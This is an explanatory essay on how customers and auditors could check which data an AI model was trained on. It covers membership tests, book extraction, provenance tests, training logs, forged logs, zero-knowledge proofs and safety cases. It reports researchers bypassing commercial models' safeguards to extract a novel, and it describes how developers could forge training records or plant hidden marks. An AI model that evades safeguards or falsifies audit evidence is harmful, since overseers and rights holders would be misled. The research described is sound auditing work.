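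In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results with 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer publishes all the training data. The best tests averaged 0.68, but much of that score came from sets of mathematics problems that the developer had added late in training. On the pretraining data, the compression test averaged only 0.59. Detection improved as models grew from one billion to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion.

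Earlier studies had reported much better results, often because the texts they compared differed in ways unrelated to training. One popular benchmark compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that used only which words appeared in an article, without using the model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones, far better than any membership test on the same benchmark. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their own texts, scores moved by up to 0.42.

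Stronger methods can succeed even on pretraining data, but the tester must first train many reference models. Few customers could do that.

### Why a low loss proves little

Anyone who accuses a developer of using a text should know how often the test would accuse an innocent one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, write this false-positive rate as

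FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f trained without x

where x is the text, f the model, T the test's score and S the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The probability is over training runs that left out x. To estimate it, the tester would have to train such models, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money. Trying the test on other texts that are certainly new to the model measures something else, namely how this model treats those texts. It does not measure how an innocent model would treat x.

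An author's unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so that he might as easily have been Leo Osborne. A model that had never seen her novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of articles and reviews about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels. This mistake would matter to a developer who had approved Wikipedia but not the novels, though not to the pump firm, which excludes articles about Harry Potter too.

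Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag samples that closely resemble a training example but were not in the training set. A positive result on the forum scan could therefore be due to training on the licensed manual.

### Letting chance choose the text

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate if the owner of a text chooses part of it at random before publication. Suppose a pump manufacturer writes five passages, each in ten versions that differ only in a meaningless serial number. It picks one version of each passage at random, publishes those five, and keeps the other 45 secret. After a model comes out, the manufacturer computes the model's loss on all 50 versions.

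If the published versions had no influence on the model, each has at most a one in ten chance of getting the lowest loss in its group. It doesn't matter whether the model happens to find some serial numbers more natural than others, because the manufacturer chose without regard to that. The probability that the model prefers all five published versions is then at most

(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

Four or more matches would occur by chance in about one in 2,200 such tests, and three or more in about one in 120. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is at most k/N if the owner chooses among N versions and accuses only when the published version ranks among the model's top k. No reference model is needed.

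A random text planted for this purpose is called a *canary*. The proof requires that the choice was random, so a careful owner would deposit all 50 versions with a third party beforehand. It also requires that the canary doesn't influence other text in the training data. A memorable serial number might turn up in forum posts, whereas a random string hidden in a web page's code probably won't. Watermarking is similar but spreads the random signal through the whole text by slightly favouring words that a secret key selects.

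Canaries have to be in place before the developer collects its data, so it is too late to add one to a scan from 2014. The developer's filters may also delete the canary's strange string but keep the rest of the manual, in which case the test misses that the model learned from the manual.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 passages at random from the excluded data, tests the model on each, and detects none. If the test could detect a share p of all the excluded passages, the probability of no detections would be

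(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the test would detect at most about 1% of the excluded passages. She can't say that the model learned from at most 1% of them, because that depends on how often the test detects a passage the model did learn from.

A model may reproduce very few of the passages it was trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage and choosing the most probable token at every step, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in only 0.74% of cases. At that rate, an auditor who tested 300 such passages would find no exact match about 11% of the time, even though all of them were in the training data.

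Testing more passages tightens the bound but doesn't extend it to other kinds of influence. For example, the pump product's ability to understand badly typed questions came from web text, and a test for memorised passages wouldn't detect that.

### Books recovered word for word

Getting a model to reproduce a text is called *extraction*. Extracting a long, unusual passage is much better evidence that the model was trained on it than a low loss, because a model that had never seen the passage would almost never produce it by chance. Short passages are weaker evidence. When Cooper and colleagues asked for only ten tokens, OLMo 2 completed 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also about 1.8% of comparable passages written after its training data ended. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rate for the newer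 passages fell to 0.04%, a single passage that had probably been in the training data after all.

A model can also reproduce a passage it was never trained on if the prompt contains it. The same researchers asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages in the prompt, and it repeated old and new ones equally well. They argue that every extraction study should include comparison texts that the model cannot have seen, and should count a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than those texts. This caution applies to the novels that Liu and colleagues recovered mostly in short runs of words, although they did check for chance matches.

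*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each step, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and the extracted passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and a little help at the ends of chapters, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel.

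The same study shows that a negative result can be misleading. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama 3.1's training data, yet less than 0.4% of it was extractable even at a threshold of 1%. Pythia's largest model was trained on the same collection of books as Llama, and at that threshold it yielded only 0.4% of the Harry Potter novel. Prompt length also affected the results. Llama's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

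Popular books are easier to extract, probably because the training data contains more copies of their text. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in the Llama 3 family, which could reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. A scan of one pump manual would be far harder to extract, so failing to extract it would give the customer very little evidence that it was excluded from training.

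Commercial models can also reproduce books, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter novel that each reproduced almost word for word in the most successful run.

| Model | Share of the novel |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
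| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4.0% could therefore reflect that refusal more than limited memorisation. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most runs recovered 10% or less.

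An auditor who can see a model's probabilities can detect much more memorised text than one who sees only its answers. In their 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author that could not have been in the model's training data. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in the newer book, apart from the newer book's quotations of older text. But the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The rest of the memorised text was far more probable than guesswork could explain, but still too improbable for a customer to see it in the model's answers.

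### Detecting a borrowed base model

A firm could claim to have trained its model from scratch on approved data when it had started from someone else's base model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that doesn't depend on finding any memorised passage. The test is named after palimpsests, parchments on which traces of erased writing remain under newer writing.

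The test relies on a language model's tendency to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier on. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the order is random. An independently trained model has no reason to favour texts that happened to come late in somebody else's training run, but a model fine-tuned from that run inherits the preference. The tester takes n texts from the base model's training data and computes

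ρ = rank correlation between ln p(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to text i, and tᵢ is the text's position in the base model's training. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many texts. If the two models are independent, ρ√n behaves roughly like a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose ρ is 0.01. With 10,000 texts, ρ√n is 1, which chance would exceed about one time in six. With a million texts it is 10, and the probability of that by chance is below 10⁻²².

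Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability that so strong a correlation would arise by chance was at most 10⁻⁸. The three models that the test came closest to missing had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their base models. This suggests that fine-tuning is unlikely to defeat the test by accident unless it also badly damages the model.

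The test also exposed a mistake in a model's documentation. Researchers often use a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia that supposedly learned from a copy of the training data with duplicates removed. Its probabilities matched the order of the data with duplicates left in, and the odds of that by chance were about 1 in 10⁶⁰. (If *CheckMIABench* used that version, its result for the largest Pythia model is unreliable, but the smaller models gave much the same result.)

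If the pump firm had claimed to train its model from scratch on the 50,000 manuals, a positive result against OLMo would refute that claim. The result would show that the model isn't independent of OLMo's training run. Training on text that OLMo generated might conceivably have a similar effect, but in that case too the model would have drawn on something other than the manuals.

A negative result would clear the firm only of using OLMo. It could have started from any of dozens of other base models, and most developers don't publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that reluctant developers could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A developer can also run the test privately if it suspects that someone has used its model.

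The test still works if the suspect model returns only words and no probabilities, but it takes more resources. Testing is much harder when the tester can't query the model and has only some text that it wrote. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens in that case. Another needs only a few hundred, but requires repeating the last part of the base model's training several times with the data in a different order.

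### Hidden marks and split halves

Because a developer can filter out canaries, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses a mark that never appears in the data. The owner of a dataset invents a secret prompt and a random secret response. She then uses her own model to craft other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient for learning the secret response. A model trained on these texts becomes more likely to give the secret response to the secret prompt, although it has seen neither. Subliminal learning, in which number sequences passed on a preference for owls, works in a similar way.

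To check a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's 20 most probable ones at each step. If the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, chance puts any given token in the top 20 with a probability of 20/49,136. For a response of five tokens, the probability that all of them are there is

(20/49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

In a test with four secrets and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probability of getting the result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The crafted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and did not noticeably reduce the model's performance on standard benchmarks.

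That share is small, but few owners could supply enough data to reach it in a large pretraining run. The mark still worked at 0.001% in one experiment, and 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million tokens, or as many as in 7,500 pump manuals. Fewer tokens might be enough, because the experiments used at most 20 billion training tokens and can't show whether the share or the absolute number matters. The owner also has to know the suspect model's tokeniser and architecture before publishing her data.

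Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that requires no planted marks and judges a whole group of examples at once. They reason that training adjusts the same parameters to fit many examples, which leaves the model's internal representations of those examples statistically related. The tester splits the suspect group into random halves and measures the dependence between their representations with a standard statistic that is near zero when the halves are independent. The tester then repeats this for two reference groups, one known to be in the training data and one known to be outside it, and checks which one the suspect group resembles more.

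The test was designed for unlearning, where retraining a model for comparison would defeat the purpose. It has worked well in some settings and badly in others, as measured by F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect test. With groups of 2,000 pictures from one dataset and a common type of image classifier, F1 was between 0.97 and 1.00. With another type of classifier and groups of 400, it was between 0.45 and 0.72, while declaring every group to be training data would have scored 0.67.

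The main experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the test would work on language models. The rule always picks one reference group or the other, and doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate. The reference groups also have to resemble the suspect group in everything except their use in training, a condition that earlier studies of membership inference failed to meet.

### Tracing an answer to a document

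The firm might try to defend its claim by showing where its answers come from. *Influence functions* estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more:

influence(d) = −∇ln p(a|x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here a is the answer to prompt x, L(d) is the loss on document d, and H is the Hessian, the same enormous table that Guo's unlearning method needs. Practical methods approximate H.

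The formula takes only the finished parameters and the text of document d, not whether the developer trained on d. If the forum scan and the licensed manual contain identical text, they get identical scores, even if the base model learned from only one of them. The result also depends on which documents the tester includes, so if the firm ranks only its 50,000 manuals, a manual will always come first.

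*Text tracing*, a simpler method, searches an index of the training data for strings of words that also appear in the model's answer. Liu and colleagues used such a search to work out where their three models had learned the novels they reproduced. They searched two collections of web text with over eight trillion tokens in total. About 61% of the extracted passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections of pirated books. This suggests that the developers had trained on whole books and not just on excerpts from websites. The evidence is circumstantial, as the researchers acknowledge, because the developers' own web data may have contained pages that the two web collections lacked.

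Model output that matches an excluded book can easily have come from another source. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations that Coates had included, among them one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. A text search would have found them in Coates's book, and an author in his position might reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had used it.

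The pump firm could make the same mistake in its own favour. It can trace "45 newton-metres" to a page and line of a licensed manual, but this match proves no more than a citation does, because the model could have learned the figure from the scan. Searching a trustworthy record of the base model's training data would at least show whether the data included the scan, but the firm has no such record.

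## Certificates, training records and cryptographic proofs

A customer who can't settle the matter by testing the finished model can ask for evidence about the training run. The simplest evidence is the developer's word. The other extreme is a mathematical proof, which she could check without trusting the developer, that every step of the run used data from a fixed list. Certificates, published summaries and logs that an auditor can partly rerun fall between the two. The pump firm controlled only the fine-tuning, so most of the evidence it can offer her covers its 50,000 manuals, not the web text its base model was trained on.

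### Certificates

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, certifies generative models whose developers had permission to use their training data. Each item of training data must come from a rights holder under a contract that covers training, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain, or belong to the developer. The developer must also check that its suppliers hold the rights they sell, and keep records of the data used for each model. KL3M, which was trained almost entirely on government documents, was the first language model to be certified.

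The pump firm's 50,000 licences would not be enough to get this certificate, because the standard also covers pretraining data and the firm has no permission for the web text used in pretraining. The firm would have to start from a base model that meets the standard, such as KL3M.

A Fairly Trained certificate is stronger evidence than a developer's own advertising, because someone outside the firm has asked about the data. But Fairly Trained relies mainly on the applicant's own description, so it might well not notice if a developer left a scraped collection out of its application.

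### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template calls for the names of large public datasets and of the websites that supplied the most text, but not for individual documents. A reader might learn that the developer scraped a certain forum but not whether it took a particular scanned manual. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

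A firm that only fine-tunes usually does not have to provide such a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Fine-tuning on one billion tokens of manuals for three passes takes about 1/5,000 of the computation of a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens. Even above the one-third threshold, the firm would have to describe only the data it had added.

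California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has no such threshold. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use as a developer, and it explicitly mentions fine-tuning. The firm would have to post a summary stating who supplied its datasets, whether copyright protects any of the material, and whether it bought or licensed the data. However, the law applies to data that the developer itself used for training, so the firm could argue that it need only describe the manuals. That summary would be accurate but omit more than 99.99% of the text the model has learned from.

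AB 412, a California bill from 2025, would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had used their works. The firm could answer for its manuals but would depend on the base model's developer to answer for the web text.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can do more with a *training record*, a log of the data, code and intermediate states of a run that others can check. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe one kind, called *proof of learning*. At each step s, the developer saves the parameters θₛ, the batch of training text bₛ and the settings. The auditor loads θₛ, repeats the step, and measures how far the result lies from the next saved parameters:

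error = ‖θₛ₊₁ − (θₛ − η ∇L(θₛ; bₛ))‖

The step passes if the error is below some tolerance.

An honest step rarely has an error of exactly zero. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reran the training of four small models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. For one that recognises handwritten digits, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on another. An auditor who set the tolerance from tests on her own machine could therefore reject an honest developer who had used different hardware.

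Rerunning every step costs as much as the original training, so auditors check a sample. If the auditor checks each step with a probability of 1%, the probability that k false steps all escape is

(1 − 0.01)^k

In the firm's case, a batch of a million tokens holds 50 manuals. The table shows how many unlicensed manuals the firm could hide in a given number of false steps.

| False steps | Unlicensed manuals | Chance that the auditor finds none of the false steps |
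|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 99% |
| 10 | 500 | 90% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 37% |
| 300 | 15,000 | 4.9% |

A verifier would have to rerun 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching a single false step. Rerunning a sample can therefore give good evidence that the firm did not train on a second large collection, but almost none that it did not train on one particular manual.

The auditor has to pick the steps after the firm has fixed its log, or the firm could alter the records of just those steps. The firm can fix the log by publishing its *hash*, a short string calculated from a file so that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash. Storage is also a difficulty, because the usual training method keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the auditor needs these as well as the parameters themselves. For a model with seven billion parameters, that makes about 84 gigabytes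 per step, or 84 terabytes for one pass through the manuals.

### Forged logs

A log can pass every check and still list the wrong data. An update depends on the batch only through its average gradient, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with one parameter, two examples with gradients of 3 and 5 would have the same effect as two with gradients of 1 and 7. A developer who wants to hide a document can therefore keep all the saved parameters and replace each batch bₛ that contained the document with another batch b′ₛ for which

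‖θₛ₊₁ − (θₛ − η ∇L(θₛ; b′ₛ))‖ ≤ tolerance

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The simplest way to find b′ₛ is to draw many random batches from the rest of the data and keep the one whose update is closest. They also prove that if two datasets come from the same distribution, a match within any given tolerance becomes almost certain as the batches get larger, because averages over many examples converge.

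After forging, the same parameters have two valid logs, one with the document and one without it, even though the developer never retrained the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot prove it left a document out by showing the final parameters, or even the whole sequence of saved ones. Such a claim has to rest on the training procedure, with outside checks that the developer followed it.

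Later researchers dispute how well forging works in practice. Baluta and colleagues argue that an auditor with the original hardware, software and random seeds should accept no error, and they prove that the known attacks cannot achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues think zero tolerance is unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available, but they find that forging usually fails anyway. When they replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than in honest reruns for two common number formats, and about 100 times larger for bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely. An auditor who had measured the normal errors would notice either difference.

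Forging a single example is easier. When the researchers used bfloat16 and replaced one example in a batch of 100, the error was between about one and ten times the honest error. Developers commonly train language models in bfloat16, and the forum scan would make up 2% of one of the firm's batches, so a firm hiding the scan would face similar conditions. However, the tests used far smaller models, and the firm would have to succeed at every step that used the scan. Errors also tended to be smallest for examples that the model already predicted well, because their gradients are close to zero. This means the easiest documents to hide are those that changed the model least at that step.

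Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a mathematical reason why forging is hard. They consider all the data points whose gradient lies within ε of a target gradient and show that these fill only a tiny part of the space of possible data. Under mild assumptions, and leaving out a constant, the volume is at most

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r depends on the model (it is 2 for linear regression). With d − r = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Drawing ordinary data at random would practically never produce such a point. A forger would have to construct odd-looking data, which an auditor might detect with statistical tests.

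The pump firm could avoid all these difficulties. The forum scan and the licensed manual contain the same sentences, so swapping one for the other leaves the gradient unchanged, and the substitute is an ordinary document. No recalculation could reveal the swap. Thudi and colleagues introduce their argument with a similar case, in which two friends have lent someone identical Lego bricks and one wants his back. A customer who cares only about the content has no reason to object, but a rights holder might, because US courts have treated pirated copies differently from lawful ones.

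Forging becomes much harder if the developer has to fix its data in advance and cannot choose the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes choosing the examples for each step with a publicly checkable random function, so the developer can't assemble a convenient batch afterwards. It would also require the developer to prove how similar the updates from the listed examples are to the update from the deleted one, to flag likely substitutes.

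### A record made during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records each training step as it happens without saving all the parameters. At every step, a program writes an entry with hashes of the batch, the optimiser's running averages, and a fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update. It signs the entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an entry without invalidating the entries after it. The program then uses a number calculated from the finished entry to decide whether to replay the step. In the experiments, it replayed 1% of steps.

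The fingerprint of a matrix of parameters W is

hash(WQ)

where Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than W. Calculating WQ is much quicker than storing W. Some changes to W leave WQ as it was, but Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few parameters. A cheat therefore has to either alter the fingerprint or change many parameters at once, which makes it easier for replays and spot checks of single parameters to catch. In a test on a model with 100 million parameters, the researchers tried to change its output on chosen texts while leaving the fingerprint intact. The fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

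For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The customer can check the resulting certificate on a single processor core, without rerunning any of the training. The record also contains a hash of every short sequence of tokens in the training data, so anyone with a document can hash it the same way and search the record for matches. Tests on a finished model can sometimes show that it trained on a text, but this search can also provide evidence that it did not.

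Checking a random sample of training steps can still miss small amounts of hidden data. Liu and Sharma detected hidden data almost every time at the amounts that earlier studies found sufficient to poison a model, but a check of 1% of steps misses a single false step 99% of the time. They argue that a dishonest developer would need about 100 complete training runs, on average, to get one past the checks. By the formula above, that figure assumes about 460 false steps, and a developer with only a few would need far fewer runs.

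The certificate depends on several assumptions. The customer must receive the starting parameters to confirm where the record begins. The declared training program must be short, because a developer could otherwise hide text in the program instead of the data. The most questionable assumption is that the developer can't forge the behaviour of the program that signs the entries, which runs on the developer's own machine. Obfuscation makes its code hard to read or modify, but Liu and Sharma assume without proof that this prevents forgery. They also describe a slower design that replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof.

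### Trusted hardware

Some processors can protect a program from the machine's owner by running it in an *enclave*, an area that other software can't read or change. On request, the chip signs a hash of the program with a key from the manufacturer. The customer compares this hash with the hash of the published training program, a procedure called *attestation*.

She then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer and assume that nobody has broken into the enclave. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) object in *ZKPROV* that enclaves remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

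The extra computation can be modest. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) computed gradients outside an enclave but selected training examples inside it, which made training 3% to 6% slower. They warn that attestation alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. A signed hash identifies the training program, but the same program could run on pirated manuals or licensed ones. The enclave would have to hash the data as well.

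### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that ties the developer to the data without disclosing it. The developer then translates each training step into a long list of equations between whole numbers.

Checking every equation would take about as long as repeating the step, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and compares those at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at a point drawn at random from q numbers with a probability of at most

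d/q

With d equal to one billion and q about 2²⁵⁴, that is less than 10⁻⁶⁷. This kind of proof covers every step of the run, so a single false step would almost certainly make it fail.

Akgül and colleagues apply the method to low-rank adapters, which reduces the number of equations. Before training starts, the pump firm would publish a hash of the base model, a description of the training program, and a commitment to the manuals. To make the commitment, it would hash each manual together with its source and licence, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. It could later show that a given manual belongs to the set by revealing about 16 hashes, because 2¹⁶ is more than 50,000.

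For each step, the firm proves that the batch came from the committed manuals, that the adapter changed as the declared program requires, and that the base model stayed frozen. A public random seed can determine the batches, which prevents the firm from forging them. The firm can also hide which manuals it used at each step, which adds about 6% to the proving time. When Akgül and colleagues altered settings such as the learning rate, the proof failed immediately.

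Proving one step took 16.8 seconds with adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. The final proof was about four megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds. The method requires rounding and approximation, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. Each step covered 64 texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so one pass through the firm's billion tokens would need about 7,600 steps. At 16.8 seconds each, the proofs would take about 36 hours.

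That may be optimistic for a large base model. Namazi and colleagues list a proving time of 620 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system for language models of around seven billion parameters. zkLLM proves only that a model calculated an answer correctly, whereas a proof of training also has to cover the gradients.

Another way to save time is to prove something about the finished model instead of each training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training with a proof about a single forward calculation, so the computation required doesn't grow with the number of steps. It handles models about 100 times larger than the largest handled by the earlier systems in its comparison. But Thudi and colleagues' argument implies that a calculation on the finished parameters can't show which data produced them, so this kind of certificate can't replace a proof of the steps.

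#### What ZKPROV leaves unproved

ZKPROV also avoids proving each step. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a record that identifies an approved dataset. The provider fine-tunes a base model on the dataset and calculates the difference ΔW between the new and old parameters in each layer. It then multiplies this difference, entry by entry, with a list of numbers v derived from the signed record, and adds up the products:

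B = ΔW · v

The provider proves that the authority signed the record, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that B is correct. Namazi and colleagues say this gives a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data.

The equations do not support that. If ΔW is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and v is (3, 5, 2), then B is 0.9, whatever data produced ΔW. A provider could obtain a signed record for a set of medical files, fine-tune on scraped forum posts instead, calculate B from the result and pass every check. The paper's soundness theorem rules out a different kind of fraud, in which the provider relies on a record the authority never signed. Skipping the training steps reduces the computation needed for the proof. The paper gives a proving time of 1.5 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another.

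*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier works on certifying models, all with formal security guarantees. Most either did not specify when the developer sees the audit data, or assumed that the developer's training data or model was trustworthy. A developer who sees the audit data before committing to a model can tailor the model to that data. Even protocols that prevent this certify a property only on the audit data.

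### Where the chain begins

If the firm fine-tuned its model with Akgül and colleagues' system and published the proof, that would be about the best evidence anyone could offer for the fine-tuning claim. But the proof starts from the base model, and the published hash only identifies that model, without showing how its parameters were produced. Suliman and colleagues note in their account of proof of learning that a valid log shows what data a model used only if the initial parameters were random.

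Namazi and colleagues motivate ZKPROV with the example of a medical professional who asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients. They write that the answer must derive from the hospital's own datasets and not from public sources. For their experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 biomedical questions. Meta had already trained that model on trillions of tokens, most of them from public sources, so even a flawless proof of the fine-tuning could not show that the model's answers draw only on the fine-tuning data.

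An isolation claim needs evidence for both parts of the chain:

random parameters → base model → finished product

Only the base model's developer can supply the evidence for the first part. At Akgül and colleagues' speed, proving a run on 15 trillion tokens would take one server about 61 years. A thousand servers could share the work and finish in about three weeks, but that speed is for adapters, and pretraining changes every parameter. The method in *Training Witnesses* looks less demanding. If its overhead stayed the same, a pretraining run of 15,000 hours would take up to 17,850 hours. But Liu and Sharma have not tested it on models above about two billion parameters. The record also has to start when training does, so the developer of an existing base model would have to train it again.

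The customer also needs to know that the starting parameters are random. A developer could take somebody else's pretrained model and present its parameters as the starting point. To rule this out, the customer can generate the starting parameters herself from a published seed and compare them with the record. She can also separately run statistical tests for a borrowed base model.

### Copies, paraphrases and labels

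Even a complete record that reaches back to random parameters can identify documents only by their exact text. In *Training Witnesses*, the hash of a run of L tokens x₁ to x_L is

(x₁ a^(L−1) + x₂ a^(L−2) + … + x_L) mod p

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. An exact copy of the run gives the same value. Changing one token, for instance by writing "Nm" for "newton-metres", gives a different value, with nothing to show that the two texts are related. Liu and Sharma's example code uses runs of 32 tokens. In a manual of 20,000 tokens, changing every 32nd token, 625 in all, would be enough to prevent any match. Nobody has to do this on purpose. If the forum scan is a poor photograph that software converted into text, it may contain that many mistakes already.

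The search can also produce false positives. A rights holder who searches for the pump manual's sentences would find them in the record even if the developer never used the forum scan, because the licensed copy has the same hashes. To distinguish the copies, the record would have to include each document's source, which a hash of the text doesn't contain.

Akgül and colleagues deal with this by including the source and licence in the hash of each document. Their proof can then show that every training example carried an approved licence label, but not that the label was correct. In a case of licence laundering, the firm could commit to the false label in good faith and prove, with a negligible chance of error, that it had followed its own policy. The commitment would at least stop the firm from changing the label after a complaint, which could help a court decide who made the mistake.

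ZKPROV leaves the same problem to the authority that signs the dataset, which Namazi and colleagues assume to be honest. That assumption may be reasonable in their hospital example, because the hospital created the records itself. An authority that signed a collection of 50,000 manuals from many manufacturers would have to check the licences with whoever granted them.

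## What would support the claim for a dangerous capability

A developer may give an evaluator of dangerous capabilities an isolation claim, that the model does not draw on hazardous data, or an *inability claim*, that the model cannot do some hazardous task or help a person do it. Developers can offer the isolation claim as a reason to believe the inability claim, but either can be true without the other.

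Suppose a developer removes from its training data every account of how attackers have broken into computers, and trains a strong model on everything else, including programming manuals and a lot of ordinary code. Given the source code of a mail server, the model finds a function that writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, and works out how to take over the server. The developer can truthfully claim that the model was isolated from those accounts, but not that it is unable to break into computers.

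A model the size of GPT-2 trained on the whole web, including virology papers, would draw on hazardous data whenever it completed a sentence about a virus. But it would become incoherent within a page and could not guide anyone through a laboratory procedure. Tests of ability therefore have to measure more than knowledge. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova's scores on WMDP and similar tests were typical of leading models. But Amazon's threshold is whether a model's instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public sources allow, so Amazon also commissioned studies with human participants.

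### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. It also reports the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

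Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a case that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability even without safeguards. They start from threats, such as a non-expert using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure, then choose test tasks that stand in for each threat, and finish with the test results. They also list *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

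Without evidence about a model's training data, the argument that it lacks a dangerous capability depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that fails every test might pass with a better prompt. Evidence about training data could help, because a model that never had the chance to learn something should also fail the tests nobody thought of.

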